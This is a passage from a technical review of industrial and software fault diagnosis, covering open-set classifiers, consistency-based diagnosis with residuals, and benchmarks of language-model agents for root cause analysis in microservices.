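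Using co-occurrence can make this problem worse. A disturbance's attributes tend to occur together because it spreads through the plant, and a model can use this to improve its predictions. But if the model infers "sticking" partly from "related to a valve", the two predictions are no longer independent evidence. KSS recombines features on the assumption that sticking has much the same effect at the condenser as at the reactor. This may not hold, because the effect of a sticking valve depends on what the valve controls.

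The descriptions can also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues list fault 12 as a random disturbance of the condenser's cooling water valve, but *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) lists it as a random variation in the water's inlet temperature. A model trained on the wrong description would learn the wrong attribute for every sample of that fault.

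In zero-shot diagnosis, an "unseen" fault has no samples but is described by a set of attributes. A fault that nobody has described is harder to diagnose. Zhao, Yue and Zhao (2024), in *Learning to better see the unseen*, warn that existing methods may give such a fault the name of an existing one. The attributes may also be too few to distinguish two faults. A list with no attribute for corrosion, for example, cannot describe a corroded pipe. Their method lets experts add faults and attributes later without storing all the old training data, but someone still has to recognise that the list is incomplete.

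### A correct alarm on irrelevant evidence

A detector that only has to notice abnormalities can also be right for the wrong reason. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues studied three types of detector on images in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020). A kernel density estimate (KDE) scores an image by its distance from normal examples. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds the image, and a large rebuilding error counts as abnormal. A deep one-class model measures how far the image's features lie from a centre.

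One of their datasets contains photographs of industrial products in which annotators had marked each defect pixel by pixel. The researchers computed a heat map for each detector and measured the map's cosine similarity to the marked defect. They subtracted this similarity from the detection score (the AUROC) to get a Clever Hans score. The middle column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

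| Product and detector | Detection | Match with the defect | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle, autoencoder | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Wood, KDE | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Zipper, deep one-class | 92.4 | 17.5 | 74.9 |

One photograph showed a bottle with a large contamination at its centre, but the autoencoder's score came from fine details near the edge. For the wood, the kernel density estimator responded more to the grain than to the small holes. For the zipper, the deep model relied mostly on the border between the fabric and the white background, although the defect was an opening in the zipper.

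Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the structure of the detectors. When an image has many pixels, the distances between random examples become nearly equal, and the KDE's score for an image x is then approximately

$$o(x) \approx \lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

where x̄ is the average normal image. Anything that differs a lot from the average raises the score, whether or not it is a defect. Collecting more normal examples does not cure this. Combining detectors of different types did bring improvements, because their weaknesses partly cancelled out.

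The same formula would cause trouble with vibration spectra. If a fan's hum differs from its average by 10 units and a crack adds 2 units at BPFO, the hum adds 100 to the score and the crack adds only 4. The detector could raise a correct alarm when the fan is loud, then miss the same crack when the fan is quiet.

The Clever Hans scores depend on the heat maps being faithful, which is uncertain. The team used a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that disagreed with Grad-CAM about the unbalanced motor. A detector that responds to the outline of a real defect would also match the marked area poorly, even though its evidence is relevant. The bottle and zipper results are harder to explain away because the heat maps highlighted entirely different areas.

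### New condition or new fault?

A new operating condition is also unfamiliar, so an open-set model may mistake it for a new fault. In the distance example, suppose a change of speed moves an ordinary outer-ring crack from 1.0 to 2.6 units from its centre, while the second nearest centre stays 10.0 units away. The model would reject the crack as unknown because 2.6 exceeds the limit of 2.4. Raising the limit to 2.8 would prevent this, but the model would also accept the broken cage, which lies at the same distance.

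Changing conditions make diagnosis difficult even when every fault is known. An extended Tennessee Eastman simulation has 28 faults and six operating modes, which differ in production rate and the ratio of the two products. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) reports that a classifier not adapted to the test mode averaged 79.2% accuracy, ranging from 67.0% to 88.5% depending on the mode.

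Li and colleagues show why having several modes makes it harder to reject unknown faults. In their network's features, fault 2 formed two separate clusters, one for each mode. A boundary wide enough to enclose both also encloses the gap between them, where an unknown fault may lie. They therefore give each fault one cluster per mode and measure distances relative to how much the cluster varies in each direction. They fit a Weibull distribution, which suits extreme values, to the largest distances in each cluster, and the model rejects a sample whose distance is too extreme under that distribution.

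On tests with two modes and one unknown fault at a time, this method reached an average accuracy of 98.0%. It classified 1.3% of unknown-fault samples as known states and rejected 1.1% of the known ones. Six other methods rejected about as few known samples but accepted over half of the unknown ones. These are among the best recent results on this plant, but every mode in the tests was also in the training data, so they don't show how the method handles new conditions. Samples from a healthy plant in a third mode might lie far from all the clusters, and the model would then report an unknown fault.

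Zhu and colleagues tested new conditions and new faults together by training a model on bearings under one operating condition and testing it under another, with extra faults that the model should reject. Their H-score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on known and unknown faults. The "physics-informed" part of the method is a first layer of wavelet filters. The network learns the filters' frequencies without any constraint linking them to shaft speed or bearing geometry.

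On the CWRU data the H-scores were between 94.6% and 98.5%, but the speeds differed by less than 4% and the known faults came from the same bearings in training and testing. The tasks also treat each pit size as a separate fault. In one task, the model is trained on an inner-ring pit of 0.007 inches and must reject an inner-ring pit of 0.021 inches as unknown. A model that recognised the mechanism of inner-ring damage would give both pits the same label, which would lower its score.

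The Paderborn tasks are more informative. The unknown fault there is combined damage to both rings, and the H-scores ranged from 79.7% to 98.8%. The lowest score came when only the radial force on the bearing changed, from 400 to 1,000 newtons, and the six competing methods scored between 53% and 65% on that task. The highest came when the speed rose from 900 to 1,500 rpm and the torque fell. The size of the change in settings therefore predicted the difficulty of the task poorly. An H-score of 79.7% could mean that the model rejected every unknown fault but identified only 66% of the known ones correctly, perhaps because it classified the effect of the new force as a new fault. It could also mean that the model identified every known fault correctly but rejected only 66% of the unknown ones. The published tables do not distinguish between these cases.

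When conditions change, a model can be better at detecting that something is wrong than at identifying the fault. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* uses "zero-shot" for tests on new conditions. In one such test, the model identified the correct state in 53.6% of cases but detected anomalies with 83.9% accuracy. In another, the figures were 54.5% and 59.0%, so the advantage is not reliable.

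*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* argues, for computer vision, that a system should detect a novelty and then identify its type before choosing a response. Machine fault diagnosis has an advantage in identifying the type, because the control system often records speed and load independently of the diagnostic model. An engineer who sees that the speed has changed can test the model on healthy recordings made at the new speed. If the model rejects those too, its rejection of a suspect recording is not evidence of a new fault.

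## Can a model of normal behaviour check a diagnosis?

When an open-set model rejects a fault as unknown, a model of normal behaviour can often narrow the search to a few components without any recordings of the fault. It can also show that the fault a classifier diagnosed could not have produced the measurements. Both uses rest on consistency-based diagnosis, which Reiter (1987) formalised in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*.

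The method starts from a description of how each component behaves when healthy and how the components connect. If the observations contradict the assumption that every component is healthy, at least one must be faulty. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would remove the contradiction, so none of them can be left out.

### Five components and one wrong sum

One of Reiter's examples is a circuit with three multipliers and two adders. The multipliers M1, M2 and M3 each receive 3 and 2, so each should output 6. Adder A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. A2 does, but A1 outputs 10.

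This contradicts two sets of assumptions:

- M1, M2 and A1 cannot all be healthy, because A1 would then output 12.
- M1, M3, A1 and A2 cannot all be healthy either. If M3 and A2 work, M2 must have output 6 to bring A2's total to 12. With M1 and A1 also working, A1 would again output 12.

Reiter calls each of these a conflict set. A diagnosis must contain at least one component from every conflict set, and no component that could be removed while still meeting that requirement. Four sets of components meet both conditions.

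| Diagnosis | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| M1 | M1 output 4 |
| A1 | A1 added 6 and 6 and output 10 |
| M2 and M3 | M2 output 4 and M3 output 8 |
| M2 and A2 | M2 output 4, and A2 added 4 and 6 and output 12 |

In Reiter's notation, SD is the description of the system, OBS the observations and AB(c) the statement that component c is abnormal. A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ for which

$$\text{SD}\cup\text{OBS}\cup\{\text{AB}(c): c\in\Delta\}\cup\{\neg\text{AB}(c): c\notin\Delta\}$$

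is free of contradiction. His procedure for finding every such set had a flaw that could make it miss some of them, which Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later corrected.

The derivation used only the rules of multiplication and addition. It required no knowledge of how multipliers break and no recording of a broken one, so this method can find an unseen fault as easily as a familiar one, provided the fault changes something that someone measures. A further measurement can shorten the list of suspects. If M2 outputs 6, only M1 and A1 remain. If it outputs 4, only the two pairs remain.

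### Which residuals can a fault disturb?

In an industrial plant, the quantities are continuous and the sensors are noisy, so measured values can differ slightly from the model's predictions even without a fault. Engineers call these differences residuals and treat one as a contradiction only when it is larger than noise would explain.

Jung (2019), in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, used a simulation of two water tanks. Water enters tank 1 at a known rate, flows into tank 2 and drains away. Sensors measure the level and outflow of each tank. Eight equations describe the healthy system. For each equation, the last column of the table below gives one fault that would violate it.

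| Equation | Relation in the healthy system | Unknown variables | Fault that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Inflow and outflow 1 change level 1 | Level 1, outflow 1 | Leak in tank 1 |
| e2 | Outflows 1 and 2 change level 2 | Level 2, outflows 1 and 2 | Leak in tank 2 |
| e3 | Level 1 determines outflow 1 | Level 1, outflow 1 | Clogged outlet of tank 1 |
| e4 | Level 2 determines outflow 2 | Level 2, outflow 2 | Clogged outlet of tank 2 |
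| e5 | A sensor reads level 1 | Level 1 | Faulty level sensor 1 |
| e6 | A sensor reads level 2 | Level 2 | Faulty level sensor 2 |
| e7 | A sensor reads outflow 1 | Outflow 1 | Faulty flow sensor 1 |
| e8 | A sensor reads outflow 2 | Outflow 2 | Faulty flow sensor 2 |

A residual requires more equations than unknown variables. Equations e3, e5 and e7, for example, contain only two unknowns, level 1 and outflow 1. The level sensor gives the level, e3 converts it into a predicted outflow, and the flow sensor gives a measured outflow to compare with the prediction. Structural analysis finds such sets from the table alone, without the exact formulas. A bearing with a single vibration sensor usually has no extra equations, which may be why work on this approach deals mostly with plants and engines.

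Jung built seven residuals from different sets of equations. Each residual can react only to faults that break an equation it uses, so every fault has a signature. The table shows four of the signatures.

| Residual | Measured value, and what the model predicts it from | Leak in tank 1 | Faulty level sensor 1 | Faulty flow sensor 1 | Clogged outlet of tank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Outflow 2, from level 2 | | | | × |
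| r2 | Outflow 1, from level 1 | | × | × | |
| r3 | Outflow 2, from outflow 1 | | | × | × |
| r4 | Level 2, from level 1 | | × | | × |
| r5 | Outflow 1, from the inflow | × | | × | |
| r6 | Level 1, from the inflow and outflow 1 | × | × | × | |
| r7 | Level 2, from the inflow | × | | | × |

### Vetoing a classifier

Suppose a separate classifier has been trained on only two faults, the clogged outlet of tank 2 and the faulty level sensor of tank 1. When Jung simulated the clogged outlet, the residuals r1 and r4 clearly changed. Both changes are compatible with a diagnosis of a clogged outlet, but the change in r1 rules out a diagnosis of a faulty level sensor, because r1 does not use that sensor.

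This classifier has not seen a leak in tank 1. A leak lowers the level, and a level sensor that reads too low would make the level appear to fall, so the classifier might well diagnose a faulty level sensor. In Jung's simulation of the leak, r5 and r6 changed. r5 compares the outflow with the inflow and does not use the level sensor, so a faulty level sensor alone could not have changed it. r5 and r6 share only equations e1 and e7, so a technician should look for a leak in tank 1 or a fault in its flow sensor.

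The leak should also have disturbed r7, but r7 did not change noticeably. Jung suggests that the model behind r7 was not accurate enough. If an engineer took the lack of a noticeable change in a residual as proof that its components were healthy, r7 would rule out the leak. Residuals r2 and r3, which also showed no noticeable change, would rule out the flow sensor, leaving no explanation. Consistency-based diagnosis avoids this by drawing conclusions only from residuals that have changed.

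The veto tests only whether the named fault fits the measurements, which is one part of causal consistency. A classifier that recognised the clogged outlet from the hum of a nearby pump would pass the veto, because its diagnosis would be correct. The residuals also could not have corrected the classifier if it had misdiagnosed the leak as a flow sensor fault.

### Networks with the structure of the plant

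Jung assumed that the exact formulas for the tanks were unknown. He replaced each unknown relation with a small neural network and connected the networks as the equations prescribe. For r5, this gives

$$\hat x_{1,t} = \xi_{5a}\big(\hat x_{1,t-1},\,u_{t-1}\big),\qquad r_{5,t} = y_{3,t}-\xi_{5b}\big(\hat x_{1,t}\big)$$

Here u is the inflow, x̂₁ is the estimated level of tank 1, y₃ is the measured outflow, and ξ₅ₐ and ξ₅ᵦ are neural networks. Jung trained all seven residuals only on simulated fault-free data.

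The level sensor's reading is not an input to r5, so no choice of weights could make r5 depend on it. Domain generalisation offers a weaker guarantee, because the network receives all the data and training only discourages it from using some of it. But leaving out a measurement does not control what a network learns from the others. In fault-free data all eight equations hold at once, so a network can learn a relation that its residual is not supposed to use. To prevent this in r6, which predicts the level from the inflow and the measured outflow, Jung did not give the network the previous level. The network could have inferred the outflow from it, and a clogged outlet would then have disturbed r6 too.

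### From two tanks to an engine

*Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (Jung, 2020) applied the idea to a real engine on a test bench, using grey-box models, which take their structure from physics and learn the rest from data. The description of the engine's air path had 94 equations and 90 unknown variables. Ten of the equations did not belong to any set with more equations than unknowns, so no residual could reveal a fault affecting them.

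A computer search found 144 candidate sets of equations. Only 17 could be turned into networks that compute each state by adding up its changes over time, as r5 does. Jung kept those that predicted the pressure at the intercooler, the pressure in the intake manifold or the air flow through the filter. He trained the networks on fault-free recordings of a standard driving cycle, then tested them on a leak and on errors in each of the three sensors. He introduced the sensor errors in the engine's control unit while the engine ran, so the controller reacted to the false readings and a fault in one sensor also changed what the others measured.

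Each residual reacted most clearly to an error in the sensor it predicted. Some hardly reacted to other faults. Three, for example, were insensitive to errors of up to 20% in the air-flow sensor. To detect small faults, Jung added up each residual over time with a CUSUM test:

$$T_t = \max\big(0,\;T_{t-1}+r_t-\nu\big)$$

The constant ν keeps the sum near zero while the engine is healthy. If ν is 0.5 and a fault raises the average residual to 0.6, the sum grows by about 0.1 per sample. The sum would pass a threshold of 10 after about five seconds at the 20 samples per second Jung used.

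A map of four residuals separated all the faults from normal operation and most of them from each other. A leak in the intake manifold overlapped with an error in the manifold's pressure sensor, which makes sense because both affect the same part of the engine.

The engine study provides weaker evidence than the tank study that residuals can locate an unseen fault. The engine has few sensors and its parts interact strongly, so the residuals share most of their equations. Comparing the equations of the disturbed residuals would therefore leave many possible causes. The faults separated on the map because they disturbed the residuals to different degrees. An engineer would need examples of each fault to know which region of the map it occupies.

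### When the model should withhold judgement

A residual network trained on one driving cycle may predict poorly under other conditions. Jung notes in the engine study that a disturbed residual can indicate either a fault or an operating mode missing from the training data.

An invented example with tank 1 shows how closely a model error can resemble a fault. Suppose the outflow equals the square root of the level, and the training data cover levels from 1 to 4, where the outflow rises from 1 to 2. At a level of 9 the true outflow is 3, but a network that extends the straight line through the two ends of its training range predicts 3.67. The measured outflow is then 18% below the prediction, just as if the outlet were partly clogged. The relation between level and outflow, e3, is part of r2, r4, r5 and r7. If their networks all make this mistake, the disturbed residuals will match the signature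 of a clogged outlet. Structural analysis cannot distinguish a wrong model of a component from a fault in that component, because both have the same signature.

Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, try to recognise unfamiliar conditions from disagreement between networks. For each residual they train M networks, each of which predicts a mean μ̂ₘ and a variance. The networks' average variance measures the noise. The spread of their means measures how unfamiliar the input is:

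$$U_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\hat\mu_m-\hat\mu_*\big)^2$$

where μ̂∗ is the average of the means. If U_epi exceeds a limit set on the training data, the method ignores the residual. Otherwise it reports a fault when the residual is more than 2.576 times its predicted standard deviation, which should happen in 1% of normal samples.

The networks were trained on normal data and tested on a simulated two-tank system, the system that doses urea into a truck's exhaust, and a gasoline engine. The table compares the method with a fixed threshold applied to every residual. Wrong alarms are those the signature table does not allow, and missed alarms are those expected from the signature table that did not occur.

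| System | Fixed threshold: wrong / missed | New method: wrong / missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two tanks | 14.1% / 21.1% | 2.2% / 43.8% |
| Truck exhaust | 13.8% / 51.1% | 4.0% / 72.9% |
| Engine | 4.8% / 54.3% | 0.4% / 67.3% |

Mohammadi and colleagues accept more missed alarms because a wrong alarm can remove the real fault from the list of possible diagnoses, while a missed alarm only leaves an extra one on it. But the method, which tests each sample separately, could not rule out a healthy engine in 38% of the faulty engine samples, averaged over the faults. It misses some alarms because it ignores unfamiliar data, which faults also produce. On the two tanks, ignoring such data accounted for most of the increase in missed alarms.

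Disagreement between networks is also an imperfect sign of unfamiliar conditions. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the networks may not disagree when the change is in an input they learned to ignore. In the square-root example, if all the networks continued along the same straight line, they would agree on the wrong outflow. Using a one-class support vector machine instead, which draws a boundary around the training inputs, gave lower overall diagnosis error on the two tanks and the truck but higher error on the engine.

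The two-tank test also showed that a residual network can learn a shortcut. Although structural analysis had specified the right inputs, one residual's network learned correlations that did not reflect the system's real behaviour, so the residual kept reacting to a fault that should not have affected it. An engineer should therefore test a residual by introducing faults that should not affect it, at least in simulation.

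### Other recent work

The engine has become a benchmark for fault diagnosis. Entrants in Linköping University's *IFAC Safeprocess 2024 Competition* had to diagnose known and unknown faults in the engine's air path, using incomplete physical models and limited data. *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (2025) evaluates six of the solutions. A new competition on the engine followed in 2025. *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) presents the winning entry, which combines learning from data with knowledge of how the engine's parts relate. Even the winning entry had difficulty transferring to the competition's unseen data.

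*Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (2025) needs no physical model, but covers only sensor faults. Its method trains one recurrent filter per sensor to detect errors in that sensor and resist errors in the others. The filters learn from healthy recordings with artificial errors added. On a machine like Jung's engine, these recordings would not show how the controller reacts to a false reading.

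*An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) applies Reiter's reasoning to a graph neural network, which learns how strongly to weight the connections between components when it forecasts their behaviour. The method compares these weights, called attention, in a model of normal operation with those in a model of faulty operation. It treats the connections that changed most as faulty interactions, then finds the smallest sets of components that account for all of them. If the connections from a pump to a valve and from the pump to a tank have both changed, the pump alone accounts for both. However, a change in attention does not contradict the assumption that the components are working, because it could also result from a new operating condition or from training a second network. In those cases, the method would identify a working component as faulty even though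 its logic was applied correctly.

### Faults that could not happen

A description of healthy behaviour does not limit how a component can fail. In the multiplier circuit, the diagnosis "M2 and M3" requires M2 to output 2 too little and M3 to output exactly 2 too much. This coincidence is logically possible, but few engineers would believe it.

Reiter's framework allows additional rules about how components fail. For example, a rule might state that a faulty multiplier can only output 0. If M1 were faulty, A1 would then output 6 instead of the observed 10, so M1 alone is no longer a diagnosis. The two pairs are ruled out for the same reason, leaving only A1. But suppose M1 really is faulty because the middle bit of its output is stuck at zero, which turns 6 (110 in binary) into 4 (100). The rule has then excluded the correct diagnosis and left only a healthy adder. Listing the ways a component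 can fail makes diagnoses more plausible but brings back the difficulty with unlisted faults.

Preferring diagnoses with fewer faulty components is another way to exclude coincidences. If components fail independently and each has a 1% chance of being faulty, a particular single fault is about 100 times more likely than a particular pair. But this preference can mislead when faults have a common cause. Suppose it rains on five neighbouring gauges, but dust has blocked four of them, so one reads 20 mm and the others read zero. Both "one faulty gauge" and "four faulty gauges" are minimal diagnoses in Reiter's sense, but the one with fewer faults is wrong. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* found that four existing detection methods struggled with large clusters of blocked gauges. Two new methods, which combine consistency-based diagnosis with probabilities and reason about all the gauges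 together, did better.

### Diagnosis and causation

Bertossi's 2026 paper connects minimal diagnoses with actual causality, a theory of what caused a particular event. It starts from the contradiction between the observations and the assumption that every component is healthy. An intervention means declaring one component abnormal. If this removes the contradiction, the component is a counterfactual cause and is also a diagnosis on its own. Other components are actual causes only together with a contingency set, the further components that must also be declared abnormal. For the descriptions of healthy behaviour considered here, Bertossi shows that a component is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis, and that the rest of the diagnosis is its contingency set.

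Each cause then receives a responsibility of 1/(1 + |Γ|), where Γ is its smallest contingency set. In the multiplier circuit, M1 and A1 each have a responsibility of 1, while M2, M3 and A2 each have 1/2. The score can help a technician decide what to inspect first, but it is not a probability because it depends only on how many components must fail together. A worn part and a new one can therefore have the same score.

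The interventions also change only assumptions about the circuit. They identify what could account for the contradiction, which is weaker than showing that a fault produced the symptom. Bertossi's 2023 article illustrates the difference with an OR gate that outputs 0 although one of its inputs is 1. Declaring the gate abnormal removes the contradiction, but an abnormal gate could output either 0 or 1, so the 0 follows from the diagnosis only if the model also specifies that a faulty OR gate outputs 0 when it should output 1. Bertossi also notes that purely logical descriptions do not distinguish causes from effects, and suggests using causal networks, whose equations run from cause to effect and can specify what each component does when healthy and when faulty.

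## Does a language model's written diagnosis trace the real fault path?

Large cloud applications usually consist of many small programs, called services, that send requests to one another. An online shop's checkout service, for example, calls a payment service to charge the customer. When something fails, engineers look for the service where the trouble began. This is called root cause analysis, and it is difficult because the symptoms often appear elsewhere. *Causely* describes a test in which engineers planted a defect in a payment service that made it reject every transaction. The service kept running and triggered no infrastructure alarm, but errors appeared in checkout, accounting and shipping.

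A fault's propagation path is the sequence of services through which it spreads. This path links the fault to its symptom, as the repeated impacts do for a cracked bearing. Faults often travel in the opposite direction to requests, because a service that waits for a slow one becomes slow itself. *Blast Radius Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the monitoring software vendor Edge Delta, points out that the service that raises the alarm is therefore usually the last one affected.

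Many researchers now give this task to agents, programs that let a language model investigate over many steps. The agent queries logs (messages the services write), metrics (measurements such as processor load) and traces (records of single requests as they pass between services). It then writes a diagnosis, which can include the path from the root cause to the symptom. If researchers know the real path, they can compare the two link by link.

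### Breaking a system on purpose

Researchers can be certain of a fault's root cause if they create the fault themselves, a method called fault injection. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) injected faults 9,152 times into Train Ticket, an open-source ticket-booking system with 50 services. Each time, they recorded four minutes of normal operation and four minutes with a fault, then reinstalled the system so that no effects carried over to the next run. The faults included killed containers, delayed network traffic and functions that returned wrong values.

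Users would not have noticed 84.4% of these faults. Some were too weak, and others were in code that no request reached. The team kept the 1,430 cases that measurably increased delays or request failures at the system's user-facing entry points. This filter removes faults that have no effect, but also those that degrade the system without users noticing.

Injecting a fault establishes where its path starts, but not how it spread. A simulation can provide both. *MATERO-RCA* (2026), a study of simulated industrial systems, pairs each faulty run with a clean run that has the same commands, starting conditions and random draws. Any difference between the two is an effect of the fault. Researchers can't repeat a run of real cloud software that exactly, so they have to reconstruct the path from the recordings.

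*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a labelling protocol called PAVE, which starts from the known fault and reasons forwards from cause to effect. In the payment example, this would mean checking whether the defect's expected effects appeared in checkout, then whether checkout's failures affected other services. An agent has the harder task of working backwards from failed orders.

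A path reconstructed in this way is still partly inferred, because a fault can spread along a link that the monitoring does not cover. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, labelled the paths of 500 Train Ticket failures from the injection records, the telemetry and the known calls between services. Two reviewers then accepted or rejected each proposed path, and they agreed in 97.4% of cases. But it is easier for reviewers to agree on a path they are shown than to draw the same path independently.

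### Finding the culprit without a path

An algorithm can often find the root cause without tracing the fault path. Fang, Zhang and colleagues showed this with a set of simple rules called SimpleRCA. It raises an alert when a metric leaves its usual range, when a service becomes several times slower than normal, or when error messages become much more frequent. It then names the service with the most alerts as the root cause, without using information about which services call each other.

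They compared these rules with the published results of leading methods on four public benchmarks, then tested the methods on their own 1,430 cases. The table shows how often each method ranked the true root cause first. The BARO figures for the older data are averages over six datasets.

| Leading method | Older data | Method on older data | Simple rules on older data | Method on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
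| BARO | RCAEval | 24% | 58% | 36% |
| Nezha | Nezha, Train Ticket | 87% | 93% | 4% |
| Eadro | Eadro, Train Ticket | 99% | 81% | 16% |
| ART | AIOps-2021 | 72% | 63% | 4% |

The simple rules did well on the older benchmarks because the faulty service usually had the most obvious symptoms. In 68% of those cases, only the service with the injected fault had pronounced symptoms. In another 18%, no service did, and in the remaining 14%, some other service had stronger symptoms. Fang and colleagues attribute Eadro's 99% largely to overlap between the patterns in its training and test data, a problem also seen in the bearing datasets.

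The alerts are real effects of the fault, so the rules do not rely on a shortcut in the strict sense. The rules fail when a fault sets off fewer alerts at its source than elsewhere, as the payment defect did. On the new cases, the simple rules ranked the root cause first only 28% of the time, behind four of the eleven leading methods (MicroRCA at 37%, BARO, MicroDig and MicroHECL) but ahead of the other seven. The eleven averaged 21%. Three methods that need training, including Eadro and ART, were scored on only a fifth of the cases, so the comparison with them is less exact.

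The new ranking also depends on how many suspects an engineer is willing to check. The simple rules placed the root cause among their top five suspects in 80% of the new cases, while the best of the leading methods, MicroDig, did so in 67%. Conspicuous symptoms are therefore less reliable in the new benchmark, but still useful for drawing up a list of suspects.

Some of the failures come from assumptions about how faults behave. Nezha, for example, assumes that a fault makes certain events more frequent. When a fault kills a service, the service stops producing events, and Nezha can treat their absence as normal operation.

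### Right service, unsupported path

Microsoft's first *OpenRCA* benchmark (2025) tested language models on 335 failures from three enterprise software systems and scored only the final answer. In January 2025, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.34% of them. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page later listed 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Neither figure shows whether the agents correctly identified how the failures had spread.

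*OpenRCA 2.0* adds step-by-step fault paths for 500 cases from several systems. Across 11 frontier language models, agents named exactly the right set of root causes in 20.7% of cases on average. They named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but they also connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. About one in five of the diagnoses that named a correct service therefore lacked a verified path, and *OpenRCA 2.0* calls these diagnoses ungrounded.

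The 76.0% figure is generous because an agent can reach it by naming several possible causes. ITBench-AA, an incident-diagnosis benchmark hosted by Hugging Face, penalises an agent for listing other services or side effects alongside the true root cause. The best model on this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%.

Newer models still do not reconstruct failure chains reliably. In Edge Delta's benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 0.726, and the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.626. The benchmark has only 17 scenarios, so small differences in its ranking mean little.

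Lu and colleagues measured how much of the path agents recovered. They collected 5,000 investigations of the 500 Train Ticket failures, using nine agent frameworks with the language model Qwen 3.5 Plus and one of them again with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If E is the set of directed links an agent reports and E* the set in the labelled path, the score is

$$\text{Edge F1} = \frac{2\,|E\cap E^*|}{|E|+|E^*|}$$

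Node F1 is the same calculation for the services, ignoring the links between them.

Suppose the payment defect spreads to checkout, and from there to accounting and shipping. An agent correctly blames payment but reports that the fault spread directly from payment to each of the other three services. Its Node F1 is 1, because it found all four services. Only one of its three links is right, so its Edge F1 is 2/6, or 0.33.

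The table shows results for five of the ten combinations. The two F1 columns cover only the cases in which the agent named a correct root cause.

| Agent framework and model | Correct root cause | Node F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| TaskWeaver, Qwen | 65.2% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
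| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Replacing Qwen with Sonnet in ThinkDepth.ai raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, but hardly changed how well the agent reconstructed the fault path when its diagnosis was correct. Sonnet's advantage was greatest on long paths. When the alarm was five links from the fault, ThinkDepth.ai found the root cause in 85.7% of cases with Sonnet and 57.1% with Qwen.

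A fault can reach the symptom by several routes, and the labels used for Edge F1 include all of them. An agent that reports two of four correct links, and no false ones, scores 0.67, so that score does not mean that a third of the reported links are false. *OpenRCA 2.0* requires only one verified path, which is easier to achieve and may partly explain why its results look better than the Edge F1 scores.

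Both studies found that agents identify services more easily than they identify the links between them. But the studies are not independent evidence, because they come from the same group in Shenzhen and share several researchers. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study that found a similar problem in software repair. Depending on the model, 0.5% to 23.2% of the coding agents' runs that passed their tests had reached the fix by a chaotic or unverified process.

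### A possible path is not the real path

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) used a weaker test of the path in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. They gave language models a list of alerts and a map of the system's services and machines and the connections between them. The models had to propose three diagnoses, each with a location, a fault type and a path. The researchers counted a path as valid if it followed connections on the map, without checking whether the fault had taken it.

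In the payment example, the map might connect payment to checkout and checkout to a recommendation service. A path along those connections would count as valid even if recommendations worked normally throughout the incident, because the test checks only whether the connections exist, not whether the fault spread along them.

The team ran 48,000 diagnoses on 300 recorded faults from two systems, MicroSS and Online Boutique. They compared three methods. In the simplest, the model received everything at once and answered in one pass. In ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and using tools to explore the map. In Plan-and-Execute, it wrote a plan and then carried it out. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of the three proposals met each criterion.

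| System and way of working | Model | Correct location and fault type | Valid path |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSS, single pass | Qwen 3 (32B) | 36% | 29% |
| MicroSS, Plan-and-Execute | Llama 3.3 | 29% | 78% |
| Online Boutique, ReAct | Qwen 3 (32B) | 8.8% | 30% |
| Online Boutique, ReAct | Llama 3.3 | 1.7% | 73% |

On Online Boutique, Llama 3.3 usually proposed a valid path but almost never the correct fault. Exploring the map had helped it describe possible paths but not find the right one. Riddell and colleagues tested open models with 3 to 104 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best current models, so the low accuracies are out of date. The gap between a valid path and a correct diagnosis depends less on the models, because the test never compares the path with the incident.

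### How the reasoning goes wrong

Riddell and colleagues also listed 16 reasoning failures in three groups. Procedural failures are mistakes in how the agent investigates, such as repeating a step without progress or ignoring results that contradict its theory. Failures specific to root cause analysis include blaming the component that reported a symptom instead of the one that caused it. General failures include inventing evidence, reversing the order of events and settling on one explanation too early.

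They used GPT-5 to look for these failures in 3,073 of the models' reasoning records, and it found an average of about five types per record. Four types were most strongly associated with wrong answers: fixing on an early explanation, stalling, choosing evidence arbitrarily and failing to update. When one of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. This does not prove that the failure caused the wrong answer, since a difficult incident could cause both.

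Lu and colleagues coded all 154 wrong diagnoses by ThinkDepth.ai by hand. A diagnosis could show several failures at once.

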